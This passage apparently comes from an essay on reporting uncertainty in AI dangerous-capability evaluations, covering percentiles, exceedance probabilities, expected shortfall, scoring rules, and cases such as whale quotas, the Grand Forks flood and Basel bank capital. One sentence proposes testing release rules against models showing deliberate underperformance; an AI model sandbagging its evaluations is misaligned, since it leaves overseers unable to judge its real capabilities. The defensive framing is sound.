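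Stating probabilities would also allow these judgements to be scored. If OpenAI had attached a probability to its "cannot rule out", the later finding that Astra was Critical would have resolved that forecast. A few dozen more resolved forecasts from several developers would begin to show how well calibrated such judgements are.

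## Decision theory: when one percentile is enough and when it fails

Decision theory, the study of how to act well when outcomes are uncertain, justifies Raftery's preference for a single percentile if the losses from error take a certain form. One particular percentile is then the best number a forecaster can report. Whether dangerous-capability evaluations meet that condition depends on the reader's losses and on the quantity being forecast.

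### The percentile that minimises expected loss

Suppose a developer must report a single number x for a quantity whose true value y will emerge later, such as the number of tasks a model solves in a fresh batch. The loss is a for every unit by which x falls short of y, and b for every unit by which it overshoots. F(x) is the probability that y turns out to be at or below x. Raising x by a small step reduces the loss by a per unit if y lies above x, which has probability 1 − F(x), and increases it by b per unit otherwise. The step lowers expected loss as long as a(1 − F(x)) is greater than bF(x). Expected loss is therefore lowest where the two are equal, at F(x) = a/(a + b).

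If underestimating is 19 times as bad per unit as overestimating, the best report is the 95th percentile, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. If the two are equally bad, the best report is the median. For the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks, 89.5% of the distribution lies below the 40% threshold, so the best report exceeds the threshold once underestimating is more than about 8.5 times as bad as overestimating.

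The result holds even when losses aren't proportional to the size of the error, as they seldom are in practice. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Tilmann Gneiting, 2011) describes a much wider class of loss functions, called generalised piecewise linear. If x is the forecast and y the outcome, the loss is a[g(y) − g(x)] for an underestimate and b[g(x) − g(y)] for an overestimate, where g is any function that never decreases. Gneiting's slides, *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, give the example of a wind farm whose output rises with the cube of the wind speed until it levels off. The operator sells any surplus at a loss and buys any shortfall on the spot market. Since more wind never means less power in this model, the 95th percentile of wind speed corresponds to the 95th percentile of power, and the best percentile still depends only on the ratio of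 a to b. Similarly, if the harm a model could do rises steeply once it can solve half the tasks, that alone would not change which percentile to report.

Gneiting also shows the converse, that if a given percentile is the best report for every distribution, the loss function must belong to this class (under mild conditions). Other loss functions require other summaries. With squared error, for example, the best report is the mean.

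A forecaster needs to know which feature of the distribution to report. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and three people forecasting them. An expert who knew how the values were generated reported the true mean each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error (0.96, against 0.97 for the expert), and the optimist had the lowest relative error. The expert did best only on squared error, the measure suited to forecasts of the mean. Similarly, if a developer publishes "our best estimate of the success rate" without saying whether it is the mean, the median or another percentile, readers don't know which error measure to judge it by.

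### Deciding whether to add safeguards

The function g can even be a single step at the capability threshold, so that an error matters only if it puts the model on the wrong side. The report then supports a yes-or-no decision, and meteorologists have a simple rule for such decisions.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, considers someone who can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather, such as ice on a road, and who otherwise suffers a loss L if it comes. Protecting always costs C, while doing nothing costs qL on average, where q is the probability of ice, so protection is worthwhile when q is greater than C/L. For safeguards on an AI model, L should be the loss that the safeguards would avoid, which is less than the whole loss if they work imperfectly.

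Suppose that a model above the threshold would create a 1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe over a year, and that a model below it would do no harm. The expected loss from a model above the threshold is then $2 billion. Safeguards costing $40 million that halved this loss would save $1 billion, so the developer should add them if the exceedance probability is above 4%. The developer should therefore add them to the 12-of-40 model, whose exceedance probability is 10.5%. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1%, the safeguards would save $100 million, the cut-off would rise to 40%, and the same test result would not justify the expense. The test cannot help a developer choose between these cut-offs, because it does not measure the chance that a model above the threshold would cause a catastrophe.

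This rule is equivalent to the percentile test, because the 95th percentile is above the threshold exactly when the exceedance probability is above 5%. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) prove the stronger result that using the percentile for this decision incurs the same penalty as using the exceedance probability, whatever the outcome.

The 95th percentile therefore suits a reader whose safeguards cost 5% of the loss they avoid. This matches the earlier ratio of 19 to 1. Adding needless safeguards wastes C, while omitting necessary ones loses L − C more than adding them would have. When C is 5% of L, L − C is 19 times C.

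### Readers with other costs or thresholds

Few readers will have exactly that ratio. Richardson collects estimates of C/L from studies of weather-dependent businesses: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. At those ratios, the raisin grower should use the 97th percentile and the road authority the 87.5th.

A yes-or-no verdict is useful to even fewer people. When Richardson evaluated a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead, users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. Probability forecasts for the same event were more valuable to every user and useful to a much wider range of them, because each could act at their own cut-off. A system card that declares a model below a threshold without giving a probability is also a yes-or-no forecast, and it may be worthless to a reader who stands to lose far more than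 safeguards would cost.

Publishing the 95th percentile solves this only for readers who share both the publisher's cost ratio and its threshold. Compare the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks with one that solved 1 of 8, using the same uniform prior for both:

| | 12 of 40 tasks | 1 of 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Point score | 30% | 12.5% |
| 50th percentile | 31% | 18% |
| 80th percentile | 37% | 30% |
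| 95th percentile | 43% | 43% |
| 99th percentile | 48% | 54% |
| Chance of a true rate above 40% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Chance of a true rate above 50% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Anyone who saw only the 95th percentiles would treat the two models alike. A regulator with a threshold of 50% and a cut-off of 1% should clear the first model and hold back the second. With a threshold of 40% and a cut-off of 8%, it should do the opposite.

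### Harm beyond the percentile

The 95th percentile marks where the worst 5% of outcomes begin and is unaffected by how bad they get. Expected shortfall is the average of those outcomes. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that expected shortfall is sensitive to the severity of losses beyond the percentile.

Two models could have the same 95th percentile for forecast damage over a year, $10 million, but very different expected shortfalls (the average damage in the worst 5% of outcomes). For the first model, the worst 5% of outcomes are spread evenly from $10 million to $20 million, so the expected shortfall is $15 million. For the second, only the outcomes between the 95th and 99th percentiles are spread evenly over that range, and the worst 1% is a catastrophe costing $50 billion, so the expected shortfall is about $10 billion.

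A developer judged on the 95th percentile would also get no credit for preventing the second model's catastrophic loss. A safeguard that capped every loss from that model at $20 million would cut its expected shortfall to $16 million but leave its 95th percentile at $10 million.

The problem is much less serious for a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. For the 12-of-40 model, the expected shortfall beyond the 95th percentile is about 46%, only three percentage points above that percentile. So a single percentile is a reasonable summary of the upper end of a distribution for a test result, but a poor one for harm.

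Expected shortfall also has a weakness, because it depends on estimates of extreme losses. If the chance of the $50 billion catastrophe were 0.5% instead of 1%, the expected shortfall would fall by half, and no test could settle which figure was right. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, cite research showing that estimates of expected shortfall are less stable than estimates of a percentile. They also cite the reply that extreme values in finance and insurance are often part of the process itself, not measurement errors, so stability doesn't make a measure that ignores them better. The reply seems right for AI catastrophes too, although it doesn't make the estimates easier.

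### Separate pathways to harm

Developers assess biological weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers separately. A reader who wants to know the combined risk cannot reliably calculate it from percentiles.

Suppose two independent pathways each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and otherwise cause no harm. Each pathway's 95th-percentile harm is zero, because 4% is less than 5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the 95th percentile of their combined harm is a catastrophe. With ten such pathways, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 34%, although the 95th percentile for each pathway is still zero.

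Reporting the 99th percentile instead would reveal these pathways but not slightly less likely ones. If ten independent pathways each had a 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe, each would show zero at the 99th percentile, although the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 8.6%.

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) require a sound measure of risk to be subadditive, meaning that the combined risk never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. Expected shortfall meets this requirement, but percentile-based methods, as they point out, do not. If a catastrophe does harm H, each 4% pathway has an expected shortfall of 0.8H, because H occurs in four-fifths of its worst 5% of outcomes. Together, the two pathways have an expected shortfall of 1.03H, which is below the sum of 1.6H. Adding up expected shortfalls may therefore overstate the total risk but will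 not understate it.

Exceedance probabilities are also easy to combine. If two pathways each have a 4% chance of exceeding their thresholds, the chance that at least one does is 7.84% if they are independent and at most 8% however they are related.

An analyst who multiplies high percentiles can also overstate harm. Suppose an estimate of harm is the product of three independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and a 95th percentile ten times its median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives a figure 1,000 times the median harm. The 95th percentile of the product is about 54 times the median, because all three factors are unlikely to be extreme together.

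### Checking a publisher's record

Readers who rely on a developer's percentiles will eventually want to know how accurate they were. The usual way to check is with a scoring function, which assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. Gneiting calls a feature of a distribution elicitable if, under some scoring function, only the feature's correct value minimizes the expected penalty. With such a function, a forecaster who wants a good score should report honestly.

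Percentiles are elicitable. Their standard scoring function, pinball loss, is the loss from the start of this section with a and b scaled to add up to one. For a 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the report and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. For the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks, the 95th percentile for a fresh batch of 40 was 19. The penalty is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 if the model then solves 12 tasks, and 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 if it solves 24.

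Suppose the developer has the correct distribution but considers misreporting the percentile. Over many batches, the honest report of 19 has the lowest penalty, averaging 0.44 per batch. Reporting 14 to make the model look safer would average 1.04, and reporting 30 out of caution would average 0.88.

Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that expected shortfall isn't elicitable, meaning that no scoring function always has its lowest expected penalty at the correct value. Suppose expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. It is 10 if a loss of 10 is certain, and also 10 if there is a 2.5% chance of losing 20 and otherwise no loss. If a coin toss decides which of these situations applies, there is a 1.25% chance of losing 20 and a 50% chance of losing 10, so the expected shortfall is 12.5. A scoring function that elicited expected shortfall would have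 its lowest expected penalty at 10 in both of the original situations. It would then also have its lowest expected penalty at 10 for the coin toss, because the expected penalty there is the average of the other two. But the correct value for the coin toss is 12.5, so no such function exists.

Expected shortfall is not elicitable alone, but Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that it is elicitable together with the percentile where it begins. A developer that publishes an expected shortfall should therefore publish the matching percentile too. Without it, outsiders have no sound score for ranking the developer's forecasts against anyone else's, though they could still test whether one developer's series of expected shortfalls fits the outcomes. Kratz and colleagues describe a growing consensus that such a test is possible and is a separate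 problem from ranking.

Even for percentiles, a test of one publisher's record can be too easy to pass. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, simulated a bank whose risk model used only long-run averages and ignored useful current information. In samples of 250 outcomes, traditional tests of whether the bank's figures were correct tended to accept this model even though a better one was available. An AI developer could similarly report the same wide distribution for every new model. Outcomes might exceed the reported 95th percentile 5% of the time, as they should, but the reports would not help anyone tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

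Fissler and colleagues recommend comparing the bank's scores with those of an agreed standard method. The regulator can then choose who bears the burden of proof. It can pass the bank unless its model is demonstrably worse than the standard, or pass it only if its model is demonstrably better. In capability evaluations, the standard could be the simple Beta formula applied to the raw count of successes. A developer that claims to have allowed for weak elicitation or related tasks would have to show that its percentiles predict new results better than the formula.

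Checking a reported percentile takes many outcomes. Suppose a developer's "95th percentile" is really its 85th, and an assessor flags the report if results from 3 or more of 20 independent batches exceed it. The assessor would miss this error about 40% of the time, and would wrongly flag a developer whose 95th percentile was accurate about 8% of the time.

For years, the record of outcomes will provide almost no evidence about which estimates of catastrophic risk are accurate. A pathway with a 4% annual chance of catastrophe has about a two-in-three chance of passing ten years without one, and a pathway with a 0.1% annual chance has a 99% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the 0.1% estimate over the 4% estimate by a factor of only 1.5. The 95th percentile of annual harm is zero for both pathways, and reporting zero would get a perfect pinball score in every year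 without a catastrophe.

### Who chooses the percentile

Choosing a percentile implies a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other, even if nobody states it. Raftery's statistics department made 23 offers to doctoral students one year, and at that number of offers the 67th percentile for lost teaching positions was zero. He later observed that the head of department seemed to have acted as if losing a position were twice as bad as having to find outside funding for a student. The International Whaling Commission's scientists avoided assigning relative values to whales and hunting because they did not expect agreement. Yet if the harm from an error is proportional to its size, the 5th percentile they chose implies that overestimating the sustainable catch is 19 times as bad as underestimating it by the same amount.

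A developer that chooses its own percentile has a stake in the outcome. Even if it must fix the percentile before the test, it can choose a lenient one and apply it in good faith.

The company may even be acting rationally. In the earlier example, safeguards costing $40 million avoided an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose only $200 million of that loss would fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost business, and the rest on the public. The company's cut-off is then 20% (the 80th percentile), while the cut-off for society as a whole is 4% (the 96th percentile). If the exceedance probability is 10.5%, the company would release the model without the safeguards and society would want them, even though both use the same distribution and decision rule.

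Scoring can't remove this conflict. A company that honestly reports the 80th percentile for years will have an excellent pinball score at the 80% level. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes scoring rules that encourage honesty about whole distributions and probabilities, but the incentive works only if the forecaster cares more about the score than about the decision. The incentive is also tiny for rare events. The Brier score, a common rule for probabilities, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A company that believes the chance of catastrophe is 4% and reports 1% raises its expected penalty by 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the profit from a release would easily outweigh.

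Whoever represents the people bearing the loss should therefore choose the percentile. For catastrophic risks, that is usually a regulator. If no regulator has set one, an exceedance probability at least lets outsiders apply their own cut-off. The developer may still have chosen a convenient threshold, as well as the tasks and the prior behind the distribution.

### A few percentiles and one exceedance probability

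A developer could respond to these objections by publishing four percentiles, say the 50th, 80th, 95th and 99th, along with one exceedance probability. These would still fit on a line or two of a system card.

Reporting several percentiles works well for readers with different cost ratios. If the reported percentiles are 31%, 37%, 43% (the 95th) and 48% (the 99th), a reader with a 45% threshold can see that the probability of exceeding it is between 1% and 5%; the actual figure is about 3%. Only a reader whose cut-off probability is between 1% and 5% needs more detail. The 99th percentiles also distinguish the 12-of-40 model from the 1-of-8 model, which the 95th percentiles did not.

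Reporting several percentiles also makes the record easier to check. Fissler and Ziegel show that scores for a set of percentiles are sums of the scores for each one. Kratz and colleagues found in simulations of banks' trading models that tests using four or more percentiles were much better at detecting faulty models than a test using one. A developer that has to publish all four percentiles also cannot leave out the inconvenient ones.

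The tail is harder to summarize with a few percentiles. Kratz and colleagues approximate expected shortfall by averaging four percentiles, which for the worst 5% are the 95th, 96.25th, 97.5th and 98.75th. For a pathway with a 4% chance of harm H, the 95th percentile is zero and the other three are H, so the average is 0.75H, close to the true 0.8H. But for the model with a 1% chance of a $50 billion catastrophe, all four percentiles are below the catastrophic loss. Their average is about $15 million, while the true expected shortfall is about $10 billion.

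A developer can fix this by reporting an exceedance probability for a level of harm rather than for a test score. "There is a 1% chance of damage above $1 billion" would alert readers to the catastrophe that the four percentiles did not show, and readers could combine it with the corresponding figure for another pathway. They still could not tell a $50 billion catastrophe from a $500 billion one without the expected shortfall, which here is the developer's estimate of the average loss if damage exceeds $1 billion.

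Four percentiles and an exceedance probability recover nearly everything that a single percentile leaves out about a success rate, provided the distribution is sound. When the quantity is harm, the exceedance probability provides most of the useful information, but how useful it is depends on whether anyone can estimate a 1% chance of catastrophe well enough to distinguish it from a 0.1% chance.

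## Institutions that have acted on a single number or percentile

Few institutions work out their losses before choosing which number to act on. The International Whaling Commission relied on a 5th percentile for about a decade without agreeing how to value a whale against a successful hunt. A university department used a table of percentiles, while the city of Grand Forks prepared for a flood using a single forecast height. Bank regulators adopted one percentile and later abandoned it.

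### Whale quotas and the 5th percentile

By the early twentieth century, commercial whalers had reduced the bowhead stock off Alaska and Siberia from at least 10,000 animals to fewer than 3,000. The Inuit, who had hunted bowheads there for about 2,000 years, still depended on them for food. The Commission wanted the stock to recover without ending the hunt, so it needed to know the replacement yield, the largest number of whales that hunters can take in a year without shrinking the population.

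Nobody can observe this number directly, so the Commission's Scientific Committee estimated it with a population model that adds births and subtracts natural deaths and kills. Until 1991, the Committee ran the model with central, high and low values for the inputs and treated the spread of results as a rough interval. It then rejected this method as statistically invalid, because the interval had no probabilistic meaning and could make a decision look safer than it was. Suppose a "low" scenario sets three independent inputs at their 10th percentiles. The chance that all three are that low is one in a thousand. But if only one input has much effect on the yield, the chance of a yield as low as the scenario's is about one in ten.

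Raftery and colleagues developed a replacement method that puts a probability distribution on each uncertain input and runs these through the model to produce a distribution for the yield. The Scientific Committee recommended the 5th percentile as the upper limit for the quota, and the Commission accepted it. From then on, policymakers mostly discussed that number and ignored the median and the rest of the distribution. The Commission was known for bitter disputes, but its members could broadly agree on this rule.

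According to NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus)* (2024), the bowhead stock grew by 3.7% a year between 1978 and 2011, from about 5,000 to about 16,820. But this growth started long before the Commission used the percentile. *Bowhead Whale Quota and Harvest, 1978-1991*, a table from a US environmental impact statement, shows that Alaskan hunters struck only 17 to 47 whales a year in those years.

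The percentile also probably did not hold the quota down. The National Marine Fisheries Service's earlier report, *Environmental Assessment for Issuing Annual Quotas to the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission* (2003), describes the Scientific Committee's advice from 1998. Four combinations of assessment methods gave 5th percentiles of 108 to 123 whales for the replacement yield, and 102 to 120 for a related, more cautious measure of allowable catch. The Committee took the lowest figure, 102, as its ceiling. In 2002 the Commission renewed a quota of 67 strikes a year, a third below that ceiling. The quota's limit on landed whales, an average of 56 a year, came from an estimate of what the hunting villages needed, based on their populations and past catches. These figures do not fit Raftery's description of the quota as slightly below the percentile. The percentile apparently served to confirm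 that the hunters' request was safe, and a median would have led to the same quota.

The stock's growth also does not show that 5% was the right level of caution. The 2003 assessment estimated the stock at about 9,860 whales, growing by 3.3% a year despite the hunt. If both estimates were right, the population was gaining about 325 whales a year in addition to those hunters took, so the true replacement yield was more than three times the ceiling.

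The percentile also depended on the choice of model. Poole and Givens, in *An exploratory assessment of the Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas stock of bowhead whales* (2001), calculated the 5th percentile of allowable catch with three versions of the population model. It was 117 whales with no random variation in births and deaths, 106 with random births and deaths, and 91 when the chance of a calf being born and surviving also varied over time. The data slightly favoured the simplest version. Poole and Givens advised care in using the percentile to set catch limits, because adding uncertainty to a model lowers its 5th percentile even without new information about the whales. Similarly, an AI developer that allowed for weak elicitation would report a higher 95th percentile than a rival that had the same test results but did not allow for it.

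A prior can also have unintended effects. *Why do Bayesian and maximum likelihood assessments of the Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas stock differ?* (Punt and Butterworth) compared a Bayesian assessment with one that used only limits on the inputs, not full prior distributions. The central estimate of the allowable catch was 215 with the Bayesian method and 267 with the other, from the same whale counts. Most of the difference arose because the population model ruled out impossible combinations of inputs. This lowered the average of one productivity measure from 3.5% to about 2.1% before the whale counts were used, even though the scientists had chosen a uniform prior to avoid favouring any value. The uniform prior for a single success rate has no such side effect, but a model of catastrophic harm with a dozen linked inputs easily could.

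The Commission has since replaced the percentile with a strike limit algorithm, a fixed procedure that turns whale counts into a safe number of strikes. According to NOAA Fisheries, the quota is now the smaller of what the hunters need and what the stock can sustain. Scientists tested candidate algorithms in simulations before recommending one. Punt and Donovan (2007), in *Developing management procedures that are robust to uncertainty*, explain that this approach is appealing because the largest errors may come from misunderstanding the system or failing to carry out the policy, and traditional assessments did not measure either. A developer could test its release rule the same way, by simulating dangerous and harmless models, adding weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance, and counting how often the rule clears a dangerous model.

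### Twenty-three offers

Each December, the statistics department at the University of Washington made binding funding offers to doctoral applicants for the following September. It lost teaching positions to students from other departments if too few applicants accepted, and had to find money elsewhere if too many did. Until 2009 it based the number of offers on expected values, and over five years it lost about four positions a year, when a typical entering class was ten.

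For 2010, Raftery forecast the number of lost positions, meaning funded positions minus the students available to fill them. He used past records to estimate how many students would accept offers or drop out, and students' current progress to estimate how many would graduate. He also asked each faculty member for a probability distribution over the number of research posts they would have. He then simulated the number of lost positions many times for each possible number of offers. Negative numbers in his table represent students without funding.

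| Lost positions | 12 offers | 17 offers | 20 offers | 23 offers | 30 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0 | −3 | −4 | −6 | −9 |
| 33rd percentile | 2 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −6 |
| 50th percentile | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| 67th percentile | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 90th percentile | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Raftery's description | Very conservative | Conservative | Break-even | Bold | Very bold |

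Each percentile reaches zero at a different number of offers. A department chair aiming for zero would have made 12 offers after seeing only the 10th percentiles, 20 after seeing only the medians, and 30 after seeing only the 90th percentiles. Choosing the percentile would effectively have decided how many offers to make, and the chair had not settled on a level of risk beforehand.

The chair made 23 offers. The 67th percentiles alone would have led to the same number, but they would not have shown the 10% chance of six or more unfunded students, which the chair needed to see before deciding to be bold. The table also compared several courses of action, which no percentile for a single action could do. A release committee faces a similar choice between a full release, a release to vetted customers and no release, because the forecast harm differs for each.

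The department "quite comfortably" funded everyone who accepted, and used the method for four successive years. This is encouraging, but one good year is little evidence of calibration, and Raftery gives no count of lost positions for the later years. He also did the forecasting and wrote the account himself.

### Forty-nine feet at Grand Forks

In spring 1997, the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. For weeks the National Weather Service had predicted a peak of 49 feet. The river reached 54 feet and forced 50,000 people from their homes, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007). The blog Progress Pond, discussing a newspaper article about the disaster, puts the height of the dikes at 52 feet.

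If the dikes were 52 feet high, the city had allowed three feet for error. Whether this was prudent depended on how far such forecasts usually miss, which a forecast of "49 feet" does not show. It also does not show whether 49 feet is the most likely peak or the highest one to prepare for. The river will exceed a median forecast half the time, but someone who takes the same number for an upper limit will think three extra feet generous.

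Suppose, for illustration, that the river's possible crests followed a bell curve centred on 49 feet with a standard deviation of three feet. The chance of the river topping a 52-foot dike would then have been about 16%, and the 95th percentile would have been 53.9 feet, almost exactly the height the river reached. Either number would have been more useful to the people building the dikes than the best guess of 49 feet. But with a standard deviation of two feet, the chance of topping the dikes would have been only about 7%, and the city might reasonably have stopped at 52 feet.

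Some residents blamed the Weather Service for an inaccurate warning. In *Who decides?* (1999), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. studied the flood forecasts and who was responsible for what. The online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century* cites the changes in forecast policy recommended after his analysis to show how even good forecasts can lead to trouble. *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, a review of the warning system, identifies breakdowns at each stage from data collection to action and criticises how forecast uncertainty was handled. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction* (Morss and Wahl, 2007) discusses who is responsible for how people use a forecast, and the conflict between wanting certainty and the risk of missing an event.

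This fits Raftery's observation that decision-makers find it easier to shift responsibility to a forecaster who gives them one number. If the Weather Service had published the chance of exceeding 52 feet, the city would have had to decide openly whether to accept that risk. If an AI developer publishes only a point score, such as 30%, a regulator may likewise mistake the testers' estimate for the most the model can do.

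The Weather Service made major changes to its flood forecasting after the 1997 Grand Forks flood. During a later Red River flood, the Reuters Events commentary *The good Lord willing and the creek don't rise* noted that forecasters now gave ranges for the peak, and cited a local newspaper's view that this was a marked improvement. Nobody can know whether a range would have saved Grand Forks, because the city might not have had the time or materials to raise its dikes by more than two feet.

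### Why bank regulators gave up a percentile

Banks hold capital to absorb trading losses. For years, international rules for large banks based the required amount on value-at-risk, a percentile of the losses a bank might make over a set period. At the 99% level over ten days, losses should exceed value-at-risk in only one ten-day period in a hundred. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international group of regulators that agrees on these rules, has called it a measure of "the worst expected loss". A hurried reader could take that phrase to mean that losses cannot go higher, just as a Grand Forks resident could have misread the flood forecast of 49 feet as a maximum.

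During the financial crisis that began in 2007, losses exceeded the required capital. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a percentile. The Committee set the percentile at 97.5% in a second paper of the same title (2013), and the Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change. After two postponements, it took effect in the Committee's framework in January 2023.

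The Committee's main reason was that value-at-risk does not capture "tail risk", the size of the losses beyond the percentile. It added that the old measure had given banks an incentive to take on such risk. Suppose a bank sells a contract that has a 0.5% chance of costing it $100 million within ten days and otherwise costs nothing. On its own, the contract has a 99% value-at-risk of zero, so the bank can collect the fee without holding capital against the loss. Its 97.5% expected shortfall is $20 million, because the loss occurs in a fifth of the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

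Lowering the level from 99% to 97.5% did not relax the requirement. The Committee expected 99% value-at-risk and 97.5% expected shortfall to capture a broadly similar amount of risk. For normally distributed losses they are nearly identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. When extreme losses are more common, expected shortfall is higher, by about 7% for a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model of volatile markets.

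The Committee also expected expected shortfall to be generally more stable than the percentile it replaced, and often less sensitive to outliers. This seems to conflict with the research cited by Kratz and colleagues, which found expected shortfall less stable than a percentile. The different levels may explain part of the disagreement. In 250 trading days, expected shortfall at the 97.5% level averages roughly the six worst losses, whereas the 99th percentile lies between the second-worst and third-worst, so a change in either of those two losses can move it a long way.

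Changing the summary statistic would not have been enough, because the old figures relied on recent data from calm markets. Under the 2013 proposal, a bank must find the worst twelve months for its portfolio in data going back to at least 2005. It calculates expected shortfall for that period using the risk factors with a long enough history, then scales the result up to allow for the missing ones. If the limited set of factors gives $40 million for the worst period and $25 million on current data, and the full set gives $30 million on current data, the requirement is 40 × 30/25, or $48 million. Weak elicitation in capability tests is equivalent to using data from a calm market, and changing the summary statistic would not correct for it either.

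The main technical objection to the change concerned backtesting, in which supervisors compare a bank's forecasts with its actual results. With value-at-risk, they only have to count the days on which losses exceeded the forecast. For an accurate one-day 99% forecast, that should happen on two or three days out of 250. Expected shortfall cannot be checked by such a simple count, and Gneiting's proof that it is not elicitable made some experts doubt whether it could be checked properly at all. In response, the Committee kept value-at-risk for backtesting and used expected shortfall to determine capital. A desk that fails the tests must use a standard formula instead of its own model.

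Counting failures can misjudge a forecast even with a year of daily results. A supervisor who flags any bank with five or more failures in 250 independent days would wrongly flag an accurate 99th-percentile forecast about 11% of the time, and would miss a forecast that was really only the 97.5th percentile about 25% of the time. No AI developer publishes close to 250 comparable forecasts a year.

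The Committee also thought the rules had come to depend too much on banks' own models, which reflected "a private view of risk". It proposed that every bank also calculate its capital with the standard formula and publish the result. This would give outsiders a common basis for comparing banks, which they lack for AI developers when each developer chooses its own tasks and methods.

### The conditions under which one percentile worked

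A single percentile suited the whaling quota better than the other decisions partly because everyone agreed on the quantity to forecast and on an acceptable level of risk. It also helped that the outcome was at least partly checkable and that one body made the decision.

| Decision | Agreed quantity | Agreed risk level | Checkable outcome | One decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale quota | Yes | Yes, 5% | Slowly, from whale counts | Yes, the Commission |
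| Admissions | Yes | No, the chair chose it from the table | Yes, within a year | Yes, the chair |
| Flood defences | Yes, river height | None stated | Yes, within weeks | No, officials and residents all had to act |
| Bank capital | Yes, trading losses | Yes, 1% | Yes, daily, except for extreme losses | Yes, the supervisor for each bank |
| AI release, judged by success on similar tasks | If the developer defines the tasks | Seldom published | Yes, with fresh tasks | Yes, for the release itself |
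| AI release, judged by harm | No | Seldom published | Hardly ever for catastrophes | Yes, for the release itself |

Bank capital met all four conditions, but the percentile failed there because a bank that runs out of capital may not survive to correct its model. An error in the whaling quota would have been easier to correct. If the whales' true replacement yield had been only 50 a year and hunters had killed 67 a year for five years, the stock would have lost about 85 of its 9,860 whales, less than 1%, and the Commission could have lowered the next quota. The fifth condition is therefore that outcomes beyond the percentile must be mild enough, or slow enough, for the institution to recover from them.

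Even for whales, checking was harder than the table suggests. A 2019 survey gave an estimate of 14,025 whales, 17% fewer than in 2011, but unusual ice had pushed the migration away from the observers, and the scientists who made the estimate did not interpret the drop as a real decline. A second survey that year gave an estimate of 17,175. NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead and beluga distribution and abundance aerial survey field report, 2025* (2026) describes another large survey, which the agency carried out to meet the Commission's requirement for a new estimate at least every ten years.

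None of these cases had a comparison group. Nobody set quotas for a similar whale stock by the median, or gave some Grand Forks residents a range and others a single number. Raftery also chose his examples from problems where probabilistic forecasts had had some success, and he had helped produce those forecasts. The cases can show how a percentile might help or mislead, but not how often.

A company could choose to meet most of the conditions when forecasting an AI model's success rate on a defined set of tasks. It could specify the tasks, state the risk it will accept and run fresh batches to check its forecasts. The fifth condition is less of a problem because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, although what a model does with its abilities after release has no such limit. For catastrophic harm, developers and regulators have not agreed on a quantity, and a wrong decision may be irreversible,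 particularly if the company has publicly released the model's weights.

The company's leadership decides on the release, so a single percentile could work inside the company much as it did at the Whaling Commission. But regulators, customers and insurers also read the system card once it is published, and each has their own decision to make. Their situation is more like that of the people of Grand Forks, who had to use the same number to decide how high to build and when to leave.

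## Experiments on how people read uncertain forecasts

Raftery argues for a single percentile on the assumption that extra numbers burden readers more than they help. Psychologists have tested this assumption, mostly with weather forecasts, by giving people different versions of the same forecast and comparing their decisions.

### Salting the roads

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked 304 students to run an imaginary road-maintenance company for 120 winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and chose whether to spend $1,000 of the company's money on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Under the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above one in six, or about 17%. Students who managed the budget well earned a few real dollars. LeClerc and the psychologist Susan Joslyn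 had published the main results in 2012.

Everyone saw the forecast temperature. One group saw nothing else, while others also saw the probability of a freeze, either as a percentage or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The last group got a recommendation from a computer system that applied the 17% rule correctly.

| What students saw | Avoidable cost per day | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
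|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and probability | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.8 |

The probability removed about a third of the avoidable cost and raised trust in the forecast. The recommendation made no statistically significant difference to either.

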